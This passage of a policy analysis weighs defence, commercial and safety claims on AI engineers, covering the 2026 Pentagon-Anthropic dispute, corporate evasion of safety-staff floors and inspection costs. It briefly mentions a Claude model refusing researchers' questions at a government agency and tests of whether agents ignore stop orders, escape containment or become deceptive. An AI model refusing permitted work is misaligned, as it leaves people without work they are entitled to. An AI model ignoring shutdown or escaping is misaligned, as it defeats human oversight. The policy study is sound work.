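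Supporters of defence work also argue that falling behind a rival is a safety risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a country with a comfortable lead over China would have room to slow down and make its systems safe, while a country in a close race would not. A developer with a 12-month lead could stop for six months to repair a dangerous fault and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind if it stopped for that long.

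The argument depends on the leader using some of its lead for safety work. Chinese officials can also use it to justify speeding up, and if both sides speed up, neither gains any time. The argument also depends on what a particular engineer would do for the armed forces. Connecting an existing model to an army's supply system may be useful, but it does not extend a country's lead in frontier AI. The argument is more persuasive for engineers who would protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service, but that is already safety work.

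### The commercial claim

Commercial employers compete for researchers mostly on pay. The best-documented individual offers date from the summer of 2025, when Meta was hiring for a new laboratory. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Bosworth replied that only a few leadership posts paid on that scale. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years, then accepted after Meta doubled it. His package averages about $62.5 million a year, roughly six times the American AI center's $10 million budget.

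The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. For ordinary engineers, that average is a better guide than such offers to what a rival employer has to match. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC. At that valuation, an employee with one hundred-thousandth of the company would own about $20 million of shares.

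Competition also extends well beyond the frontier developers. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) examines about ten million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025 and finds that the extra pay for AI skills rose fastest at small and medium-sized firms. Advertisements for AI jobs were also more likely than comparable ones to offer remote work and parental leave. An employer with classified networks will struggle to match the offer of remote work. The study covers only advertised terms, so it leaves out private bargaining and the largest pay packages.

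Developers can argue that safety research depends on their commercial work, which is a better argument for keeping their engineers than their ability to pay. Anthropic has long said that it needs frontier models to do useful safety research, and that revenue from customers pays for those models. If a reservation took so many product engineers that the company fell behind, its safety team would lose funding and access to the newest systems.

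The argument that commercial work pays for safety research is much weaker for one engineer than for a whole workforce. If a company spends 2 per cent of its revenue on safety, a product engineer would have to bring in $50 million a year to pay for one safety researcher who costs $1 million a year. Some engineers may bring in that much, but moving an average one to safety would probably produce more safety work. The argument also assumes that extra revenue reaches the safety team. A company that wanted outsiders to rely on this could promise the team a percentage of revenue.

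### Work that serves more than one claim

In cyber defence, all three employers often want the same work done. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would deploy Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and repairing software faults, to protect important systems. According to news reports that the California court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it. A repair to widely used software protects both an army and a bank, so the engineer who makes it satisfies several employers' claims and nobody has to rank them.

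Testing military systems is another job that defence employers and safety teams share. Before a new Claude model goes into operational use, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test how it responds to realistic prompts and compare the results with those of earlier models and people. If an evaluator discovers that an agent ignores orders to stop, a safety team needs to know. But the armed forces may classify the result, and then it will help nobody else. An agreement to share staff therefore needs a rule about which findings staff can take back to their safety teams.

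Employers' interests stop overlapping when they disagree about whether to build a system at all. Testers can make an autonomous weapon more reliable, but a safety researcher who thinks nobody should use such weapons may not see that as reducing harm.

### The February ultimatum

The Pentagon's 2026 disagreement with Anthropic is the clearest recent example of a government using several kinds of power on one AI developer. However, the disagreement was about a product, and nobody tried to conscript an engineer.

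Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon had gone well until then. The company received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. That autumn, officials asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two.

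Anthropic refused to allow autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It refused to allow mass surveillance partly because it thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans. The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how to fight, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception, an arrangement that a commander would understandably dislike.

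On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without restrictions. Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that the two threats seemed at odds, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national defence and the second as essential to it. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told her that no government had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

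Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

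The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on a four-page memorandum in which Michael argued that a hostile supplier could disable or alter its model during a war. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

### The court rulings

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. The court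 upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

| Point at issue | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk, under the statute | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge thought so |
| Did Anthropic's public criticism cause the designation? | Yes, so it was unlawful retaliation | No, the refused contract term did |
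| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | The urgency excused the lack of one |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation remains in force |

Judge Lin relied heavily on the government's own conduct. The Pentagon had praised Claude for two years while the same restrictions applied. Its lawyers eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. She also noted that officials prepared the factual case for the designation only after Hegseth had announced it. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

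Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the appeals judges recognised a different kind of risk. They thought the Pentagon's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in combat was reasonable whatever Anthropic's motives, and they cited a case in which Claude had refused researchers' questions at a government agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

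In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute sided with the Pentagon, arguing that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. But Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials told the appeals court that Anthropic's position strengthened America's lead in AI, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

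Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks this one is likely to succeed because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured presidents since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from military work, although the California injunction blocks the wider boycott.

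### A customer that also regulates and recruits

The Pentagon could have switched to another developer, as an ordinary customer can when it dislikes a supplier's terms. It went further because the state has powers that private customers lack. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted it. A company in that position may give way even if it expects to win in court.

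Michael holds several of these roles. He negotiated the contract and wrote the memorandum describing Anthropic as a threat. His organisation helps run War Force, and he is a vice chair of the president's task force on advanced AI. Nothing suggests that he used the dispute to recruit anyone. But if the same task force approved safety reservations, a developer could reasonably worry that it would lose its reserved staff if it refused a military contract.

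A reservation would give officials a new protection to withhold. Under a scheme like Ukraine's, a ministry could remove a company's accreditation, and its safety engineers would lose their protection along with its other staff. The appeals court's reasoning makes this worry more serious. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether a logistics firm that refused to send employees into a war zone without protection would now count as a risk. A developer that kept its safety team off a weapons project might ask the same about itself, but the comparison may not hold because the statute concerns tampering with products.

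Developers have conflicting roles too. Anthropic's restrictions protected people outside the contract, but they also gave a private company some influence over military decisions. A company could similarly exploit a safety reservation by classifying as safety staff any engineers it did not want to lend. Neither the buyer nor the seller should therefore make the final decision on who is reserved.

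### Whether AI staff will do defence work

A rule that assigns engineers to defence will work only if enough of them accept the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. This gave the impression that AI specialists would not work for the armed forces.

In a survey published in 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked 160 AI professionals at American companies about Pentagon-funded work. Most felt positive or neutral about it, and they were more willing to do it if the project was humanitarian. The chance to work on interesting problems attracted them, and their most common worry was how the Pentagon would use the results. The sample was small, and people who disliked the subject may have ignored the invitation.

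Also before the recent boom, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Most strongly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but few strongly opposed work on military logistics. The two surveys are consistent if people object to particular uses more than to the employer. Both are a poor guide to opinion in 2026, because frontier AI staff now know far more about what their models can do, and the war in Ukraine may have changed opinions about defence work in either direction.

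No comparable survey appears to cover the period since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Some employees have taken sides in court. A group of 38 people from major AI companies told Judge Lin that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the risks, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the Washington case. These people chose to come forward, so their filings don't show what most of their colleagues think. Supporting Anthropic's restrictions also doesn't mean refusing defence work, since Anthropic itself was doing defence work when the dispute began.

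An agency could learn more by asking about specific jobs. The same engineer would probably give very different answers to "Would you spend six months testing an army's defences against hackers?" and "Would you work on target selection?" The agency should consider these answers when deciding how many people to assign. If ten of 40 engineers would rather resign than do a job, assigning all 40 provides 30 people for defence and deprives everyone else of the ten who resign.

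### How wartime governments shared out metals and physicists

In the Second World War, the United States first tried to settle rival claims with priority ratings. Manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. Procurement officers gave out the ratings, and each had good reason to want the highest one for his own tanks or ships.

According to R. Elberton Smith's official history, *The Army and Economic Mobilization* (1959), so many orders received the top rating, A-1, that officials divided it into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. When A-1-a also became crowded, they added AA grades above it in 1942, with AAA for emergencies. If a mill can make 100 tons of copper and customers hold top-rated orders for 140, the mill cannot tell from the rating which 40 tons to refuse. Adding a higher grade helps only until officers give it to too many orders as well.

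The War Production Board replaced this system for steel, copper and aluminium with the Controlled Materials Plan, which it announced in November 1942 and fully applied from July 1943. Each quarter the Army, the Navy and other agencies said how much metal they needed. A committee cut the total to match the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment to divide among its contractors. An agency that wanted more copper for tanks then had to take it from its own truck production, and the Navy could no longer reduce the Army's share by marking more orders urgent. Agencies could still exaggerate their initial requests, and factories still used ratings to decide which orders to fill first. The government rationed metals between military and civilian production again in the Korean War, as Rozenshtein notes.

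Britain used a committee to allocate the physicists and engineers who could work on radar. The three armed services, the ministries that supplied them, radio manufacturers and universities all wanted them. Representatives of the departments compared their claims and decided where the specialists should go, with the help of the Central Register. They could consider what a particular man knew, which matters more in allocating physicists than in allocating a material such as copper. This was practical because there were so few specialists and the departments shared the goal of winning the war. Members of a modern committee would disagree about whether the most urgent danger is China, an uncontrolled AI system or a competitor's next product.

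It is hard to say how well the British committee chose, because nobody can tell what the physicists would have achieved elsewhere.

### Four rules applied to a team of 50

In a hypothetical example, a frontier developer has a team of 50 engineers who find and repair weaknesses in AI agents. The company's safety researchers want 30 of them to test whether the next model can escape its closed environment. The Pentagon wants 40 to secure agents on military networks, and the product division wants 35 to protect customers. The three requests total 105 engineers.

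| Rule | Who decides | Safety | Defence | Products | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked priorities, with defence first and safety second | Whoever sets the ranking | 10 | 40 | 0 | Too many claims reach the top rank |
| Fixed allotments of 40, 30 and 30 per cent | Whoever sets the shares | 20 | 15 | 15 | The shares go out of date, and teams may be too small to work |
| Case-by-case board | The board's members | 20, plus 10 shared with defence | 10, plus 10 shared with safety | 10 | It is slow, and powerful members can dominate it |
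| Price, without a subsidy | Employers with money, and the engineers | 0 | 15 | 35 | Benefits to outsiders count for nothing |

Ranked priorities give defence everyone it asks for, however little the last few engineers contribute. The Pentagon's fortieth engineer may do routine checks while the safety researchers go without someone who could find a serious fault. If safety advocates then persuade the government to give their work the top rank too, the top-ranked claims total 70 people when only 50 are available, and someone has to divide them by another method. Ranks are most useful for a few days in an emergency, when speed matters more than a good division.

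With fixed allotments, safety work keeps its 20 engineers however urgent the other claims sound. Each employer decides how to use its own share, so officials do not have to judge individual projects. But people are harder to divide than copper. If only three of the 50 understand the software that contains the agents, each of the three groups could get one, and perhaps none could do the job alone. A 40 per cent share could also leave safety staff idle between major tests while the Pentagon is short of people, unless the rule lets employers lend their allotments.

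Ten of the Pentagon's jobs involve testing whether military agents obey an order to stop. The safety researchers also want the results of those tests, so a board could count those ten engineers towards both claims. It could also keep the three containment specialists together and send them to each group in turn. The board's decisions would depend heavily on its members. If the defence ministry chairs it and supplies secret evidence that the others can't examine, the ministry will usually win. A board that took three months over each case would also be too slow to help with a model due for release in two months.

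Allocating engineers by price leaves them free to refuse a job. Suppose the product division will pay $2 million a year for each engineer, the Pentagon's contractor $1.5 million and the safety group $1 million. The product division hires 35, the contractor hires the other 15 and the safety group hires none. A subsidy of $1.1 million per safety engineer would raise the safety group's bid to $2.1 million, enough to hire all 30 it wants, and the other 20 would go to the product division. The subsidy would cost $33 million a year, more than three times the American AI center's budget. It would be worth paying if each engineer's safety work saved outsiders more than $1.1 million a year, but nobody has measured that. The Pentagon could then raise its own bid, and two parts of the government would be bidding against each other with taxpayers' money.

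The first three rules divide posts and budgets, but they cannot keep an engineer in a post she dislikes, because in the United States and Britain she can normally resign. Every rule therefore depends partly on pay and on whether the engineers accept the work.

A combination would probably work better than any one of the four. A developer could reserve 20 posts for safety and let employers compete for the other 30. In an emergency, a small board could lend the people in the safety posts to another employer for a fixed period, such as 60 days, and would have to vote again to extend the loan. Without that limit, claimants would call every job an emergency, as wartime procurement officers did with their orders. The board would have to exclude officials who buy AI for the armed forces and managers who sell it, and hear from the developer before reassigning anyone.

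## Enforcing a reservation and detecting evasion

A developer required to keep 20 of its 50 agent-security engineers on safety work could fill all 20 posts on paper while changing little in practice. An inspector could catch this only with access to the right records.

### Five ways around a staff floor

| Evasion | What an inspector might notice | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, or reporting existing work as safety without changing it | The safety team grows as a neighbouring team shrinks, and nobody's projects change | Job descriptions, project assignments and code contributions from before and after |
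| Assigning the weakest staff | Safety staff have lower pay and grades, and people join the team after poor reviews | Payroll by team, performance ratings before each transfer, promotions |
| Hiring replacements for capability work | The capability team is back to its old size within months | Vacancies and start dates by team, and each team's use of AI agents |
| Starving the team of compute | Safety experiments wait longer than other jobs or run only at quiet times | Queue logs showing each request, its priority and when it started |
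| Moving capability work to a contractor or another country | Payments to outside firms or foreign subsidiaries rise as the capability team at home shrinks | Accounts for the whole corporate group, contracts, and log-ins to code and chips |

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A new team may recruit mostly junior people, and a safety experiment may wait because it needs an unusually secure environment. An inspector can use the signs to decide where to look, and the records to help establish what happened.

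A minimum safety headcount does not stop a company from assigning its weakest staff to safety. Suppose 100 safety staff earn an average of $400,000 each and 900 other technical staff earn an average of $1 million. Safety staff then make up 10 per cent of the technical workforce but receive only 4.3 per cent of its pay. Setting a minimum for safety's share of technical pay would expose the difference. If that were the only requirement, however, a company could meet it by hiring a few very expensive stars, so the rule would need both minimums.

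Hiring replacements counts as evasion only if the rule is meant to slow capability work. If the aim is to have more people on safety, a company that moves 50 engineers to safety and then hires another 50 for its products has complied. A percentage floor limits replacement hiring because the required number of safety staff grows with the company, but it does not limit the use of AI agents, which no headcount includes.

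### What Chinese companies did at a research threshold

The best evidence on relabelling comes from InnoCom, a Chinese programme that cut a company's income tax rate to 15 per cent if it spent at least a set share of sales on research and development (R&D), met other conditions and passed a special audit. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied the programme's effects using tax records from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year.

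Before 2008 the R&D threshold was 5 per cent of sales for every company. A reform that year set it at 6 per cent for small companies, 4 per cent for medium-sized ones and 3 per cent for large ones, and lowered the ordinary tax rate for domestic companies from 33 to 25 per cent. The lower InnoCom rate applied to all of a company's profit, so reaching the threshold could save far more in tax than the extra research cost. A large company with sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million could spend another 1 million yuan to raise its R&D from 2.9 to 3 per cent of sales and save about 10 million in tax.

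Large companies bunched at 3 per cent, medium-sized ones at 4 and small ones at 6, and no group bunched at another group's threshold. If companies had ignored the thresholds, the number reporting each level of R&D would have changed smoothly. Large foreign-owned companies showed no clear bunching before 2008, when they already had low tax rates, but began to bunch at 3 per cent once the reform ended those rates.

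The researchers fitted a curve to the companies too far from the threshold to respond to it, and used it to estimate what the others would have reported without the programme. In 2011, reported R&D as a share of sales was about 25 per cent higher than this estimate among the large companies in the affected range, 17 per cent higher among medium-sized companies and 10 per cent higher among small ones.

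Some of the reported increase was other spending relabelled as R&D. Chinese accounts record R&D under administrative expenses, alongside items such as office salaries and business travel. Chen and colleagues found that recorded spending on those other items dropped sharply at the threshold, though a company that simply did more research would have no obvious reason to cut it there. At large companies the drop was 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. They found no such drop when they checked companies at thresholds set for other sizes of company, and no sign that companies had manipulated their sales figures.

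Some of the drop may be legitimate, because a company might actually have cut its office costs to pay for research, or found research that its accountants had missed. When the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop was legitimate, most of their other estimates barely changed. Using a model of companies' decisions, they estimated that relabelling made up 24.2 per cent of reported R&D on average, with 4.3 per cent for the company at the tenth percentile and 42.3 per cent for the one at the ninetieth.

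Relabelling's share of the increase in reported research is less certain than its share of the total. A company that reported research worth 3 per cent of sales and relabelled 24.2 per cent of it did real research worth 2.27 per cent. If its real research had risen by 16.4 per cent, as the median participant's did in the model, it would have started from 1.95 per cent, and relabelling would account for 0.73 of the 1.05 percentage point rise, or about 70 per cent. An earlier working paper with the same title, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), used a different method and estimated that relabelling was about 30 per cent of the increase. On either estimate, the programme produced some extra research, but less than companies reported.

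### Why a safety floor invites the same response

A safety-staff floor would reward companies for meeting a threshold, which they could do by reclassifying staff who do related work. Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 80 work on safety and 150 on reliability and ordinary security. A 10 per cent floor would require 20 more safety staff. The cheapest way to comply would be to relabel 20 of the 150 as safety staff, and because the boundary of safety work is disputed, the company could defend many of the new titles.

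Staff may be even easier to relabel than spending. InnoCom also required companies to have at least 10 per cent of their workers in R&D, but Chen and colleagues note that the tax authorities had trouble verifying who a company's employees were and what they did. Invoices from suppliers gave officials some check on invented spending, but suppliers can't confirm what a company's engineers worked on.

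An inspector of AI developers could not use the Chinese study's method, because bunching shows up only among large numbers of companies and there are only a handful of frontier developers. If three of them reported 10.1 per cent, that would be suspicious but would prove little. As an equivalent to checking administrative expenses, the inspector would have to check which teams shrank when the safety team grew and whether the people who changed titles also changed projects.

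InnoCom was voluntary, so a company with no promising research could stay out and pay the ordinary tax rate. In the model, the participants with the poorest research opportunities relabelled the most. A compulsory floor would also cover developers with few good safety projects or nobody to lead them, and they would have the strongest reason to relabel. The model also implies that overstating R&D slightly cost companies little, but that the cost rose quickly as the exaggeration grew. A developer two people short of its floor is therefore more likely to cover the whole gap with false claims than one 80 people short.

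Instead of using a threshold, a government could subsidise every safety researcher. In the model of Chinese R&D, an ordinary tax credit worked better than a threshold when relabelling was rare. When a quarter of reported R&D was relabelled, the credit cost the government more than the threshold for each extra unit of real research. The threshold had an advantage because officials could concentrate their audits on the few companies that applied. There are so few frontier AI developers that auditors could concentrate on them under either design, so the threshold would lose most of this advantage.

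### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

A proposal from the AI Futures Project, inspired by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, would require companies to publish the work they do on reserved compute. This would avoid the argument over which work counts as safety research. If a developer used the chips to find a way of training models 10 per cent faster, its rivals could all use the method, but the developer alone would have paid for the experiments.

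Requiring publication should discourage capability work without eliminating it. The company has to use the reserved chips for something, and a published method that makes training cheaper still saves it money, even if its rivals save as much, whereas a published safety result may save it nothing. Publication would also spread any capability gain to every developer, including foreign ones. Outsiders who read the results could spot the worst abuses.

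By default, companies would publish all the code and the results of every job run on the reserved compute, except in categories a regulator had approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. A researcher who needed to withhold something else could appeal to an outside auditor, who would see the complete records. The auditor could approve the redaction but would have to ensure the company still published any capability advance. Regulators would adjust the exceptions until the compute was producing safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the floor from its initial 5 per cent or so towards 25 per cent.

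That last decision would be hard because existing benchmarks measure safety progress poorly. A regulator would probably have to ask experts whether the work was any good, and publication would at least let them read it. The rule itself does not require the work to be useful, so a company could meet its floor with large experiments that nobody needed.

The exceptions matter because some of the most useful safety research depends on secret code. A researcher who wants to know whether the company's newest training method makes models deceptive needs to run that method. If she had to publish the code, her managers would probably make her use an older or simplified version, and her findings might not apply to the model customers receive. If the auditor lets her withhold the code, the result is more relevant, but outsiders can't reproduce it and have to trust the auditor's judgment that the code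 hides no capability work. The AI Futures Project is unsure how to balance these concerns.

It considers one alternative about as promising. Auditors would privately check that the reserved compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its own models. The regulator would then adjust the floor for those gains. This would protect secret code, but auditors would again have to decide what counts as safety research.

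### Whether the rule could cover people

The AI Futures Project lists human AI researchers among the possible targets of a policy to slow AI development, but its publication rule covers compute. Extending the rule to people would be difficult because chip use leaves better records than people's work does. Gan cites work showing that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or serving customers, although telling safety research from capability research is harder. A computer logs when a job started and how many chips it used, whereas an engineer reports her own hours and can help the capability team over lunch without leaving a record.

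Some safety staff also can't safely publish much of their work. An engineer who protects model weights would help thieves by describing her defences. If only published work counted, a company would have a reason to move her out of the reservation and replace her with someone who writes papers.

A workable version might count researchers' time towards the required minimum only if they spent it on projects in a public register. Each entry would list the research question, the number of people and the compute, and the company would publish the results by a set date. An auditor could approve confidential entries for security work and check them against the engineers' code contributions and meetings. This would make it harder to pass off a product team as a safety team, because rivals and former colleagues could read the register and object. It would not show whether the researchers were any good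 or force them to write down everything they learned.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Confidential entries and redactions depend on outsiders who can see the company's records. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Before then, outside evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in use, and testing the model alone can't reveal those. Apollo, an evaluator, benefits from the demand for this work,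 but its argument also applies to staffing, because nobody can tell from a finished model how many people worked on its safety.

Anthropic was the first to act, naming the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. By 15 October it had also begun giving a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

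Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. It is unclear whether Accenture meets that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits, in which the non-profits would use their own money.

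OpenAI took longer, signing agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo's team, for example, has six people for four months, or two person-years. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of late September, in which developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

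Companies brought in these evaluators to assess risks from models, so auditing a staff floor would be an extra job. They are better placed to do it than anyone outside, because they can talk to safety researchers and see which experiments run. But the companies can restrict or end their access. An inspector enforcing a legal floor would need a right to enter and see records, and the AI Futures Project thinks a government agency might need an act of Congress to compel an audit.

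### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees often know about evasion before an inspector does. For example, a researcher knows if her manager has renamed her job, and a safety lead knows how often the company has refused her requests for chips. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute, though it would prefer to have auditors inside the company too.

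Staff will not report much if they expect to lose their jobs. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. That fear would make an inspector's interviews less useful, whoever is right about the dismissals. A reservation should therefore name the people to whom staff may show confidential staffing and compute records, so that staff know what is allowed.

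Existing law protects only some whistleblowers. Fist and colleagues explain that a California law, SB 53, could protect an employee who reasonably believes that automated AI research creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. Quietly missing a voluntary staffing pledge would probably do neither. If the staffing floor were a legal duty, the employee would have a better claim to protection. A federal whistleblower bill introduced in May 2025 would go further, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026.

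If developers regularly disclosed their staffing, whistleblowers could report when the figures were false. Fist and colleagues want developers to publish how their research staffing is changing and how they divide their compute among tasks, but they do not recommend making this compulsory. Voluntary figures would be a weak basis for a penalty, so a legal minimum for safety staffing would need a standard report, signed by a named executive who would be liable for false statements.

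The penalty should fall on the company, since managers decide how to label and assign people, although wartime governments often punished workers who left their posts. To deter evasion, a fine has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. If a developer saves $40 million a year by leaving 40 safety posts empty, and inspectors have a one in four chance of catching it, the fine must be more than $160 million. The fine could need to be much higher, because the $40 million leaves out what the people meant for those posts might earn the company in product work.

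A heavy fine for missing the floor would make relabelling more attractive unless the fine for false reporting was heavier still. In the Chinese model, larger tax cuts produced more real research but also raised the share of R&D that companies relabelled. A regulator could let companies that honestly report a shortfall make up the missing person-years the next year, and keep the large fines for companies that conceal one.

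Vague definitions would make any penalty easier to abuse. The AI Futures Project would ideally limit the risk each company takes, as judged by outside assessors, but warns that a hostile government could abuse such judgements more easily than a compute floor. A breach of a compute floor is easier to prove, which leaves officials less room to punish a company they dislike or excuse one they favour. A staff floor falls between the two, because inspectors can count employees objectively but must use judgement to decide which of them do safety work. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, developers would have reason to want fines appealed to someone other than the agency that issued them.

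### How many people inspection would need

Inspectors who can tell safety work from capability work could usually do safety work themselves, so each inspector reduces the pool of people available for safety work, which the reservation is meant to protect.

METR's team at Anthropic has six people. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks this is far too few to audit a frontier developer, because they must read a huge number of internal documents while designing their own tests. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

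Checking a staff floor is a narrower task. Suppose a developer has 100 reserved staff, and inspectors check each of them and another 100 people in neighbouring teams twice a year. At eight hours per check, including an interview, this takes 3,200 hours a year, or about two full-time inspectors. Two more could examine the compute logs, one could rule on redactions and confidential projects, and one could follow payments to contractors and foreign subsidiaries. That makes six inspectors per company, or 24 for the four developers in Glass.ai's count. If the companies resisted or the records were poor, 20 per company might be more realistic, or 80 in all.

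Not all of these inspectors need to understand machine learning. Accountants can check payroll and contracts, and employment lawyers can interview staff about pressure from managers. If half the inspectors needed technical skill, inspection would take 12 to 40 people from the pool, equivalent to about 3 to 11 per cent of the 373 safety staff Glass.ai found. AI systems could do some of the reading. The AI Futures Project notes that they suit confidential audits because an auditor can wipe their memory afterwards, although using a developer's own model to inspect that developer would be awkward.

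Inspection is worth this only if it prevents enough evasion. Suppose a floor led the four companies to report 500 safety staff and 24 per cent of them were relabelled, as in the Chinese model, which may be a poor guide to AI developers. The companies would then have 380 real safety staff and 120 who were safety staff in name only. If inspection moved half of the 120 into real safety work, safety would gain 60 people. After subtracting the skilled inspectors, the net gain would be 48 people with the smaller inspectorate and 20 with the larger one.

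## Effects on pay, mobility and research output, with a worked example

An inspector can confirm that 60 people have moved into safety work without knowing what the move cost or how much research it added. Nobody has measured either effect for AI safety, because no government has tried reserving researchers and engineers for it. The nearest evidence comes from economists' studies of sudden increases in government research spending, a legal change that made it harder for inventors to change employers, and small grants to scientists who might otherwise have given up research.

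### How much of the money goes into higher pay

If a government or charity spends more on safety researchers, the number it gets depends on the labour supply elasticity, which is the percentage rise in people available when pay rises by one per cent. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 per cent pay rise brings in about 5 per cent more people. Elasticity is low when a skill takes years to learn and higher when people can easily switch from similar jobs.

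Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from the identity *E* = *N* × *w*, where *E* is spending on researchers, *N* is the number of researchers and *w* is their average pay. A bigger budget can therefore raise either the number or the pay. If the number of researchers is fixed, all the extra money goes into pay and the country gets no more research.

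Between that extreme and an unlimited supply, extra money goes partly to higher pay and partly to more people. If pay rises by a factor of *p* and the elasticity is *ε*, the number of people rises by a factor of *p*^*ε* and spending by a factor of *p*^(1+*ε*). With 30 per cent more money and an elasticity of 0.5, *p*^1.5 = 1.3, so *p* is 1.19. Pay rises by 19 per cent and the number of people by about 9 per cent.

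| Elasticity | Rise in pay | Rise in people | Cost of each extra person, in old salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | No extra people |
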